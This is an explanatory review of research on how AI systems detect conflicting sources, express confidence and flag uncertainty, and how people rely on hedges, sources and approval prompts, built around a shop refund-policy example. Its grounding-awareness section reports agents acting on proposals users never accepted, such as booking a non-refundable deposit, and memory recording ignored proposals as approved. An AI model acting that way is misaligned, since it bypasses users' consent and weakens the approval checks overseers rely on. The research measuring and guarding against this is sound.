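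The test had 2,293 cases from existing datasets, including ambiguous questions, planted falsehoods and matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90 per cent of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 98 per cent of the cases without one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well. When the researchers examined 50 errors, they attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the datasets, so the models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

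But most of the conflict-free cases were easy because they paired a claim with one document that supported it and two about something else. The opinion questions were harder because all the documents were about the same topic. On those questions, the three models reported a conflict in 14 to 29 per cent of the cases that had none.

The test also starts with the right documents already gathered. A shop's system would first have to find them, and Yang and colleagues found that memory systems often return only one side of a conflict. Comparing every entry with every other is slow. Liu and colleagues needed about six hours to run their 2,293 cases through Claude Haiku 4.5. A system with a large store therefore has to choose which entries to compare, and it will miss conflicts between those it doesn't.

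### Missed conflicts and false alarms

A detector that flags more cases usually misses fewer conflicts and raises more false alarms. The table below shows this for an imaginary system that makes 1,000 comparisons, 100 of which involve a real conflict. The figures are based on the three models' error rates on the opinion questions.

| Detector | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
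|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94 | 6 | 148 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 2 | 262 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97 | 3 | 125 | 44% |

Switching from Gemini to Claude would catch four more conflicts and add 114 false alarms, or nearly 30 for each extra conflict. GPT-5.4-mini catches more conflicts than Gemini with fewer false alarms, so a better detector can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. The difference in false alarms is weak evidence, however, because the dataset had only 79 opinion questions without a conflict, and GPT-5.4-mini got just two more of them right than Gemini did.

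A larger share of the alarms are false when conflicts are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 comparisons involved a real conflict, Claude would raise about 288 false alarms to catch them. In practice, many pairs of entries, such as the opening hours and the refund rule, would be easy to recognize as compatible, so the false alarms would come mainly from entries on the same subject.

SemanticCommit is designed to miss fewer conflicts, even if that means more false alarms. The extra alarms do almost no harm if they only go into a log, but much more if each one interrupts the manager.

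### Naming the kind of conflict

Knowing that the page and the email differ doesn't tell the assistant how to respond. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, distinguish five situations and say what an answer should do in each:

| Situation | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Sources give the date the *Titanic* sailed in more or less detail | Answer plainly, without hedging |
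| Complementary information | The biggest airport depends on whether one counts land or passengers | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Sources disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | Older pages give a lower number of countries that recognize same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure, and mention the older ones if useful |
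| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a television series | Ignore that page and answer from reliable ones |

The researchers collected 458 questions with an average of nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled each question and resolved their disagreements by discussion, and a third reviewed the result. Five models then tried to label the same questions. They agreed with the annotators in 53 to 65 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for always answering "no conflict", the most common label. The best model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better.

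A better model may not be enough, as the manager's email illustrates. If she meant only sale items, the two periods are complementary. If she meant everything, the page is outdated, and if she mistyped the number, the email is misinformation. The right label depends on a fact that neither text contains, and none of the five labels means "impossible to tell from these sources". A model that has to pick one will therefore settle a question that the sources leave open. If it picks "outdated", it can follow the recommended behaviour perfectly by telling the customer "14 days" and leaving out the page.

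### Reporting the conflict in an answer

Cattan and colleagues also had models answer the questions, and used a language model to judge whether each answer handled the sources appropriately. The judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. Given only the question and the search results, the models responded appropriately in 59 to 68 per cent of cases. When the researchers also told the models the correct kind of conflict, the average rose by 24 points and every model scored about 88 per cent or higher. The models can therefore write these answers, but often fail to work out which kind of answer fits the sources.

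Ordinary quality checks would have missed most of this problem, because an answer can cite a real page for everything it contains and still leave out a page that contradicts it. Even without help, the models' answers included the correct fact, where there was one, about nine times in ten, and the sources supported more than 90 per cent of their factual sentences.

The researchers also had the model itself name the kind of conflict before answering. The figures below are the percentages of appropriate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode.

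| Situation | No help | Model names the kind first | Model is told the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Without help, the model handled barely a third of the conflicting opinions properly. When it failed, it usually gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. Naming the kind of conflict first doubled its score on these questions but lowered its score by a few points on questions with no conflict, where its typical mistake was to hedge about something the sources agreed on. The trade-off is worthwhile if conflicts are common, but the extra hedging could outweigh the gain if the sources give a plain answer to nearly every question.

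Liu and colleagues looked at longer texts, using a metric that breaks a text into single claims and measures the share that some sources support and others contradict. A lower score is better. "The shop gives refunds within 30 days" would count, because the policy page supports it and the email contradicts it. "The page gives 30 days, but a later email gives 14" would not count if the metric keeps it as one claim, because each source supports part of it.

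Three models wrote short reports on 100 topics from documents known to disagree. With no instruction about disagreement, 51 to 54 per cent of their claims were supported by some sources and contradicted by others. Asking the models to consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by only one or two percentage points. Detailed rules about hedging and attribution did no better overall, and for Qwen3-32B the share rose from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent.

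These figures don't mean that the reports hid half of the disagreements. If a report attributes one view to one source and the opposite view to another, a reader would call that balanced, but the metric might split it into two claims and count each as one-sided. The researchers suspect that this penalized the detailed rules. Most documents that addressed a claim also supported it, so some of the omitted objections may have deserved little space. The study gives better evidence that general instructions change little than it does about how often models mislead readers.

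Specific feedback worked better. In another experiment, models answered questions about common misconceptions by choosing between two options. The detector checked each answer against the search results, and the model answered again with a list of the conflicts it had found. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent with instructions alone. Where the detector had found conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right ones wrong. Three other models improved by less.

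One of the spoiled answers had correctly stated that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, but the model changed the answer because several documents claimed that chewing it was illegal too. The detector treats all sources as equal, so it can show that sources disagree but not which of them to believe. For the shop, this suggests running detection as a separate step and passing the assistant the result, along with where each claim came from, instead of just telling the assistant to be balanced.

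### How models choose between sources

A model that receives conflicting sources but doesn't report the conflict has to follow one side. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) examined which side models tend to follow. They generated artificial risk levels that rose or fell over time, and presented them either as a series of numbers or as a written summary. The model received two sources that pointed to opposite predictions, only one of which was right, and had to say whether the next value would be high or low.

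In some tests, the newer of two sources was always right. In others, the two covered the same period, but one seemed unreliable because half of its numbers were missing or a note described the observations behind it as incomplete or corrupted. The models favored the newer source more consistently than they favored the more reliable one. So if the shop's system adds the provenance label "unconfirmed" to the manager's email, a model may still give more weight to the email's date than to the label.

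Forecasts from an outside tool misled the models most. The prompt stated that the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see, so the forecast added no information. In many tests, the Qwen3 and Gemma models still followed the wrong forecast almost every time when it came after the observations. Llama and Mistral followed it less often. An assistant that consults other software could make the same mistake by trusting a program's summary of a refund policy over the policy itself.

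Whatever came last in the prompt also tended to have more influence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found the opposite bias, towards evidence that came earlier, so a developer can't rely on one fixed order to cancel the effect.

All seven models were open-weight and had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently. The models also had to answer either "high" or "low", so the results show which evidence they favour when they can't report a disagreement, but not whether they would report one if they could.

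### Telling an accepted proposal from an ignored one

An approval step requires the system to know whether the user agreed. Chen and colleagues, who devised the scenario about cold sales pitches, call this ability *grounding awareness*. In dialogue research, to "ground" something means to establish that both people understand and accept it.

Each of the 160 scenarios has five versions, for a total of 800 tests. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user may accept the offer, ignore it and ask how to get grass stains out of jeans, accept it only for friends from a painting class, or accept it and change the arrangement later. In the fifth version, the assistant never makes the offer. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should reply yes if the user accepted the offer for all invitations,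 and should ask the user if they ignored it.

The researchers score *sensitivity* as the share of matched pairs in which the agent acts after acceptance and also asks after being ignored. An agent that always acts or always asks scores 0, and one that tossed a coin each time would score about 0.25. They tested four models, each with no memory, with the full conversation history, and with four memory systems:

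| Model | No memory | Full history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Every score is lower than a coin flip's. A low score mostly means that an agent did the same thing whether the user had accepted the proposal or ignored it, rather than choosing at random. Poor memory does not fully explain the scores, since MemOS with the Qwen model scored 0.75 on a test of keeping up with changed facts but 0.11 on this one.

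Storing more of the conversation could make the problem worse. When the researchers added the assistant's proposals to Mem0's entries without recording how the user had replied, the Qwen model acted on 53 per cent of ignored proposals, up from 26 per cent. In one case, an agent had to decide whether to book a campsite with a non-refundable $95 deposit. Three models asked first when they had only MemOS's entries, but all three booked it when they also received the assistant's old suggestion, which the user had never accepted.

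Most of the models did better when the list of proposals they received noted whether the user had accepted each one. Adding these notes raised Qwen's sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.34 and DeepSeek's from 0.07 to 0.41, but Gemini's stayed near zero. In a separate test, DeepSeek's reasoning mode did not make up for missing notes. Its sensitivity was 0.73 with both reasoning and notes, but only 0.07 with reasoning alone.

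Hermes and OpenJarvis, the two complete personal agents that had recorded nearly all the unacknowledged proposals they stored as confirmed, scored between 0.06 and 0.21. When a user had accepted a proposal only for certain cases, OpenJarvis kept that restriction in just 4 to 11 per cent of the entries it stored. Memory spared users some needless questions, but it also raised the share of ignored proposals that the agents acted on by 4 to 14 percentage points.

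This failure would let a change bypass an approval step. Suppose the assistant asks the manager, "Shall I apply 14 days to all purchases?" and she replies with a question about a delivery. The approval queue lists the change as pending, but the memory system also processes the conversation and may store "The manager wants 14 days for all purchases". The next time a customer asks about a refund, the assistant finds this entry and follows it as her instruction, although she never approved it. The false entry could also hide the original conflict, because it appears to explain what her email meant. Keeping pending proposals out of search results, as memorywire does, doesn't prevent this if they can enter the store another way.

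Chen and colleagues' remedy, Grounding Layer, keeps a separate ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and with what limits. Before the agent does anything with consequences, such as sending a message, the layer checks the ledger and the original dialogue, and blocks the action if the user hasn't agreed. With LangMem, the share of tests in which the agent acted without permission fell from 30 to 9 per cent for DeepSeek and from 44 to 8 per cent for Qwen. Sensitivity rose in all ten combinations tested, but only to between 0.36 and 0.56, so many errors remained. For Qwen with MemOS, the ledger added no significant benefit over a version that applied the same rules directly to the dialogue. Enforcing the rules before an action seems to account for much of the gain.

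Acceptance is also less clear in real conversations. The researchers examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real chats. Users explicitly accepted 7 per cent, ignored 24 per cent, and carried on with 41 per cent without agreeing to them. If the assistant offers to draft all the shop's replies in a friendlier tone and the manager answers "mention the sale too", she has probably accepted the offer for this reply. It is doubtful whether she has accepted it for every later one, and an approval step can settle that only if the assistant asks her.

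### How far to trust a stated confidence

A system can also show doubt about a single claim by stating how confident it is. ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of

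(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90 per cent sure scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so low scores are good and confident mistakes are expensive. Guessing among four options and always stating 25 per cent gives an average of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had one minute per question and internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. That model was among the newest in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Opus 4.6 scored well even though it tended to state less confidence than its results justified.

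Other tests found much larger errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models scoring only 16 to 29 per cent on a hard ten-option exam gave confidence figures 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Overconfidence varied by task, so a good result on one set of questions doesn't show that a model's confidence figures will be reliable in a shop.

The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several current models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 per cent and got 97.1 per cent of answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average of 97.8 per cent but got only 84.3 per cent right. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating an average of 89.3 per cent and getting 97.1 per cent right.

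Sánchez also tested six models on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. The models got 83 to 89 per cent right when the folder held only the relevant files, and 68 to 81 per cent when it also held irrelevant ones. He reports that they expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The study is small and by one researcher at a company, and some of its conclusions depend on how the automatic grader scored the answers. But searching a cluttered folder resembles using a knowledge store much more than answering a quiz does.

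Even perfect calibration may not help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy. If the shop's assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and attaches "80 per cent" to every answer, it has no calibration error, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. To be useful, confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called *discrimination*.

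Models may contain better information about their own errors than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated confidence to match that signal made calibration four to seven times better. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell models as an online service often don't provide.

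*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. The shop could use the assistant's confidence by having staff check any refund answer that falls below a certain level. That might catch a figure from a blurred scan, but it could easily miss one taken from the manager's email. If the search returns only that email, the assistant has one clear source that gives 14 days and little reason to report low confidence.

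## What people do when a system shows doubt or disagreement

Suppose the shop's assistant finds both the policy page and the email, and warns anyone who asks about the refund period that it is in doubt. The warning is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Some may ignore it, and others may stop believing anything the assistant says, including the opening hours.

### Measuring whether a warning helps

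The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, but lower trust is not an improvement in itself. A customer who rejects a correct answer about refunds (*underreliance*) can lose as much as one who accepts a wrong answer (*overreliance*). An experiment on warnings therefore has to include both right and wrong answers and measure reliance on each separately.

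*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people followed an AI system's answers to yes-or-no medical questions when the answers did and didn't include an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows the results.

| | Answer without hedge | Answer with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| System right: people followed it | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| System wrong: people followed it | 67.2% | 52.0% |

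The hedge reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points but increased underreliance by 12. Whether it helps overall depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. If 20 out of 100 were wrong, the hedge would stop people from following about three wrong answers and lead them to reject about nine right ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the hedge is worth adding only when the answer has at least a 43 per cent chance of being wrong. If following a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be for a drug allergy, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent.

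These thresholds are rough, because the figures come from an exploratory analysis of one experiment and people might react differently to a system that is usually right. But they show why a system shouldn't attach the same disclaimer to every answer. Most of its answers will be right, so the disclaimer will mainly discourage people from relying on correct ones.

### Hedging in words

Kim and colleagues recruited 404 people online and gave each eight questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other. Participants could look up anything they liked.

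| Group | Correct answers overall | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. On questions the system got wrong, people who saw either kind of hedge were still much less accurate than the group without AI, probably because 93 per cent of answers in that group drew on an internet search, compared with 19 per cent in the group that saw unhedged AI answers. Seeing an AI answer discouraged people from searching, and the hedges only partly reversed this.

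The first-person hedges may also have made people more careful about answers that had no hedge. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6 per cent of the questions right, against 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge. But they were also less inclined to use the system again, which could be a problem for a shop if customers give up on an assistant that is usually right.

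People also disagreed about what a hedge meant. Most thought the system couldn't answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting or unreliable information. A few suspected that the company wanted to avoid liability, or that the system was trying to appear thoughtful. People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5 per cent, against 41.3 for first-person hedges) and less likely to blame the system's own limits (7.4 per cent, against 20.7). The hedges were random, so none of these explanations was correct, but a real system could remove the guesswork by giving the reason for its hedge.

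Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 judgements, so the order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. A developer who changes "I'm fairly sure" to "I'm not sure, maybe" to sound modest could lead most users to reject the answer, whether or not it is right.

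Numbers avoid some of this vagueness. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a numerical confidence score improved people's decisions, but they note that even experts often misread probabilities.

### What readers take the model to know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's internal confidence from what it writes. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, then showed people only the answer and the model's explanation. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model's answer to each was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

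The researchers compared people with models by pairing right answers with wrong ones and measuring how often the right one received higher confidence. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs, while the readers' confidence was higher for it in only 59 or 60 per cent. The explanations sounded convincing whether the answers were right or wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

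Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared long explanations, short ones, and a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. This effect is a problem for any system that tries to be open by writing more. Three paragraphs about the history of the shop's refund policy could make the answer seem better established than it is.

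When the wording matched the model's internal confidence ("not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high), people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so the effect needs testing in a live system.

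But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. The questions needed specialist knowledge that few participants had. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better answer to replace it with. A customer who reads that the refund period is uncertain has the same problem unless the assistant tells him how to find out what it is.

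### Highlighting doubtful passages or hiding them

A warning can also mark the exact words in doubt. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 IBM employees, who read short biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43 per cent of the facts in a biography were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could check a linked Wikipedia page first.

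| What participants saw | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The original text | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted in orange | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted in blue | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed and marked "[..]" | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vaguer | 90% |

In the last version, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". The last two versions did significantly better than orange highlights. The difference between orange highlights and the original text was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that highlighting made people do worse, but it gives no evidence that highlighting helped. People also trusted the system more when it hid its doubtful statements. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study in which participants were confused that an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

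This finding challenges the view that a system should always show uncertainty. If a statement is known to be false, the system should remove it, since a reader gains little from seeing it in orange. But the researchers relied on human fact-checkers' labels, so the system removed or blurred only statements already found to be wrong. A real detector would hide some true statements and leave some false ones in place.

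In the refund conflict, nobody has established which period is wrong. If the assistant removed "14 days" because it seemed doubtful, it would settle the conflict silently, and the manager's instruction might disappear. The assistant could honestly give a vaguer answer, "at least 14 days", because that is true under either rule.

### Seeing answers and sources that disagree

A system can also show disagreement directly by giving readers more than one answer. In an experiment, 252 people from the UK and US read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then answered questions about the content. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

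People who saw passages that disagreed thought less of the AI's abilities. They also understood the content somewhat better, after the researchers controlled for how many passages were correct and which came first. Several participants said the disagreement had made them stop and think. The improvement in understanding was statistically significant with two passages but not with three.

The likely reason is that three passages can produce a majority. When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people who first guessed differently adopted the AI's answer. When the passages split two to one, 38 of 54 people still went with the majority. They included 11 of the 16 who started with the right answer and then saw two passages that contradicted it. The experiment used only one question, but it suggests that an assistant should group entries copied from the same page, so that staff see two claims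 about refunds rather than three entries against one.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at contradictions within a single answer. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noticed that participants treated contradictory statements as a sign not to rely on it. They then had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model, varying whether its responses were right, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

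Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, which fits with Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length. Sources worked better because they increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this result depends on very few examples. The contradictions were also the model's own mistakes, and readers had to spot them for themselves, whereas a system that had detected the refund conflict could point it out.

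Links to sources can also give people unwarranted confidence. In the same experiment, people who saw links were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. In the earlier medical experiment, participants clicked a link for only about a third of the questions, and one said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. A link labelled "Refund policy" next to "14 days" could reassure a customer even though the linked page gives 30. Quoting the relevant words from each source in the message would let users see the disagreement without clicking.

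### A trial with Wikipedia editors

The people in these experiments mostly didn't know the subjects they were asked about. Someone who maintains a knowledge store is usually better equipped to resolve a conflict. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool built to help such people. It takes a fact from one Wikipedia article and searches the others for anything that contradicts it. For example, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gave the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his birth year as 1902, which would make him 34.

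The researchers found that showing people the retrieved passages on their own could confuse them, so they had CLAIRE explain unfamiliar terms and distinguish people or things with similar names. Many apparent contradictions are not real. For example, two articles can give different birth years for "Jonathan Browning" because one refers to an American gunsmith and the other to his son.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE, a tool for finding inconsistencies, as a browser extension. It highlighted a suspect claim and opened a panel with an explanation, links to the conflicting evidence, and a way to accept or reject the finding. Each editor spent 30 minutes on one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another without it, using any other tools they wanted, including search engines and chatbots. They identified 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven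 of the eight felt more confident in finding them.

That is a large gain, but the trial had only eight participants and used articles that the researchers had chosen because they contained several inconsistencies. In an ordinary article, a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong. When the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 facts sampled at random from Wikipedia, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them, just over half. The researchers also don't report how often editors in the trial accepted a wrong flag.

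The editors noticed false alarms. One agreed in principle that a tool should flag doubtful cases but was "very annoyed every time it was wrong". Another complained that the tool treated Palladian architecture as incompatible with styles such as Georgian, and so flagged a whole list of buildings. The explanation made that mistake easy to identify because an editor could see the assumption behind it. With only a coloured highlight, an editor would have had to work out what was supposed to be wrong with each building.

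CLAIRE helped editors mainly with searching. They said that the hard part without it was finding other articles on the same subject. Once they had both passages, they could often judge the conflict themselves. The shop's manager would find this even easier, since she knows what she meant by "14 days".

### Evidence without a recommendation

CLAIRE still suggests a conclusion when it flags a claim as inconsistent. Most decision-support systems recommend an option and explain why, leaving the user only to accept or reject it. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the user considers the possible options and the system gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any.

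Suppose the manager is away and a colleague has to deal with the coat. If the manager wrote "14 days" in reply to a question about the summer sale, an evaluative system might show the colleague this:

| Possible meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days for all purchases | The email mentions no exceptions | The policy page still gives 30 days |
| 14 days for sale items only | She was answering a question about the sale | The email itself doesn't mention the sale |
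| A typing error | No other document gives 14 days | She has not corrected it since |

The table gives the colleague a reason to check whether the coat was in the sale. Checking might settle this case but leave the policy question open.

Such a display takes longer to read than a recommendation, and many people would rather have an answer. It can also create false balance, because three rows with one point on each side look equally plausible even if one is far-fetched. The choice of evidence can steer the user too. If the system failed to find the colleague's question about the sale, it would make the first row look stronger without recommending anything.

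Semnani and colleagues used a similar idea when they built a dataset of Wikipedia contradictions. They showed the people labelling each fact the reasoning for treating it as consistent with the rest of Wikipedia and the reasoning for treating it as inconsistent. They did not compare this with a one-sided explanation, so we can't tell whether seeing both sides improved people's judgement.

In the shop's case, the design suits the colleague better than it suits the manager or the customer. The manager already knows what she intended, so she needs only a clear question. The customer can't change the policy and has no use for a list of possible readings.

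### How to word the refund conflict

The message should therefore depend on who reads it. Here are a poor and a better version for the manager, and for the customer who asks on day 20:

| Reader | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | "I may have conflicting information about refunds. Please check your knowledge base." | "Our policy page gives 30 days for refunds. Your email on Monday said '14 days' but not for which purchases. I'm still telling customers 30 days. Does 14 days apply to all purchases, or only sale items?" |
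| Customer | "I'm not completely sure, but you can probably still return the coat." | "Our policy page allows 30 days, but the shop may have shortened this. I've recorded that you asked today, and I've asked the manager to confirm. You can leave the coat with us or keep it until she replies." |

The manager can tell from the poor version that something is wrong, but not what. She would have to search for the conflict herself, which CLAIRE's users found the hardest part of the job. The better version names both sources and quotes her exact words, because a paraphrase such as "you changed the period to 14 days" would hide the ambiguity she needs to resolve. The better version also describes what the assistant is doing in the meantime, so she can judge how urgent the question is.

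Below the message, she should be able to choose "all purchases", "sale items only", "something else" or "decide later". She needs "something else" in case the assistant has misunderstood the email altogether.

In the poor version for the customer, "I'm not completely sure" could mean that the assistant has misread a page, that it can't find the policy, or that the shop is protecting itself. "Probably" then leaves him to decide whether to risk the bus fare. He can't check, because he can't see the manager's email. The better version gives the reason for the doubt in one sentence and offers him two options. It leaves out the email's wording and the possible exception for sale items, which he couldn't resolve. The assistant should send this version only if it has recorded the request and contacted the manager.

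Both better versions are deliberately short because extra explanation tends to make people more confident without improving their judgment. The evidence for the other choices is less direct, since the experiments tested hedges, sources and contradictions mostly on people with no special knowledge of the answer. The manager has that knowledge, so a precise question may help her more than these results suggest. A shop could check this by giving staff a mix of real and false conflicts and counting how many of each they settle correctly.

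## Whether people check the changes they approve

A precise question about the refund rule protects the shop only if the manager reads it before she clicks "all purchases". The record will look the same whether she clicks without reading or first spends ten minutes comparing her email with the policy page.

Reviewers who approve changes without checking them have a low *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects or corrects. Companies more often publish the *approval rate*, the share of all proposals that a reviewer accepts, because they can measure it by counting clicks, without finding out which proposals were wrong.

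### Why the approval rate can't reveal rubber-stamping

Suppose the assistant drafts 100 changes, five of them wrong, and three people each review the whole set.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes rejected | Good changes rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything perfectly | 5 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Rejects five changes carelessly, all of them good | 0 | 5 | 95% | 0% |
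| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The perfect reviewer and the careless one have the same approval rate, although one stopped every error and the other let all five through.

The best-known recent approval rates don't show whether users check what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who caught every dangerous one would still approve 99.9 per cent.

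Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to act. They may read plans more carefully, but more plans may also deserve rejection, because a plan gives the agent more room to misjudge what the user wants.

The approval rate also leaves out whatever users allow in advance. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. If a manager told the assistant never to ask about refunds again, later refunds would not appear in the approval rate.

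### Three better signs

The most direct test is to plant known errors among the proposals and count how many the reviewer catches. A precise estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If the manager caught 10 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The system must also prevent a planted error from taking effect if she approves it.

Time per decision is easier to collect, but it is useful only for identifying approvals made without checking. Nobody can compare an email with a policy page in one second, so a very fast approval is good evidence that the manager did not check. A slow approval doesn't show that the manager checked, because they may have been interrupted.

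Later corrections reveal errors that the reviewer missed. If staff keep reversing changes that the manager approved, her checks are missing something. But a count of corrections includes only the errors somebody noticed, and a shop might never notice that it had been paying refunds it meant to refuse.

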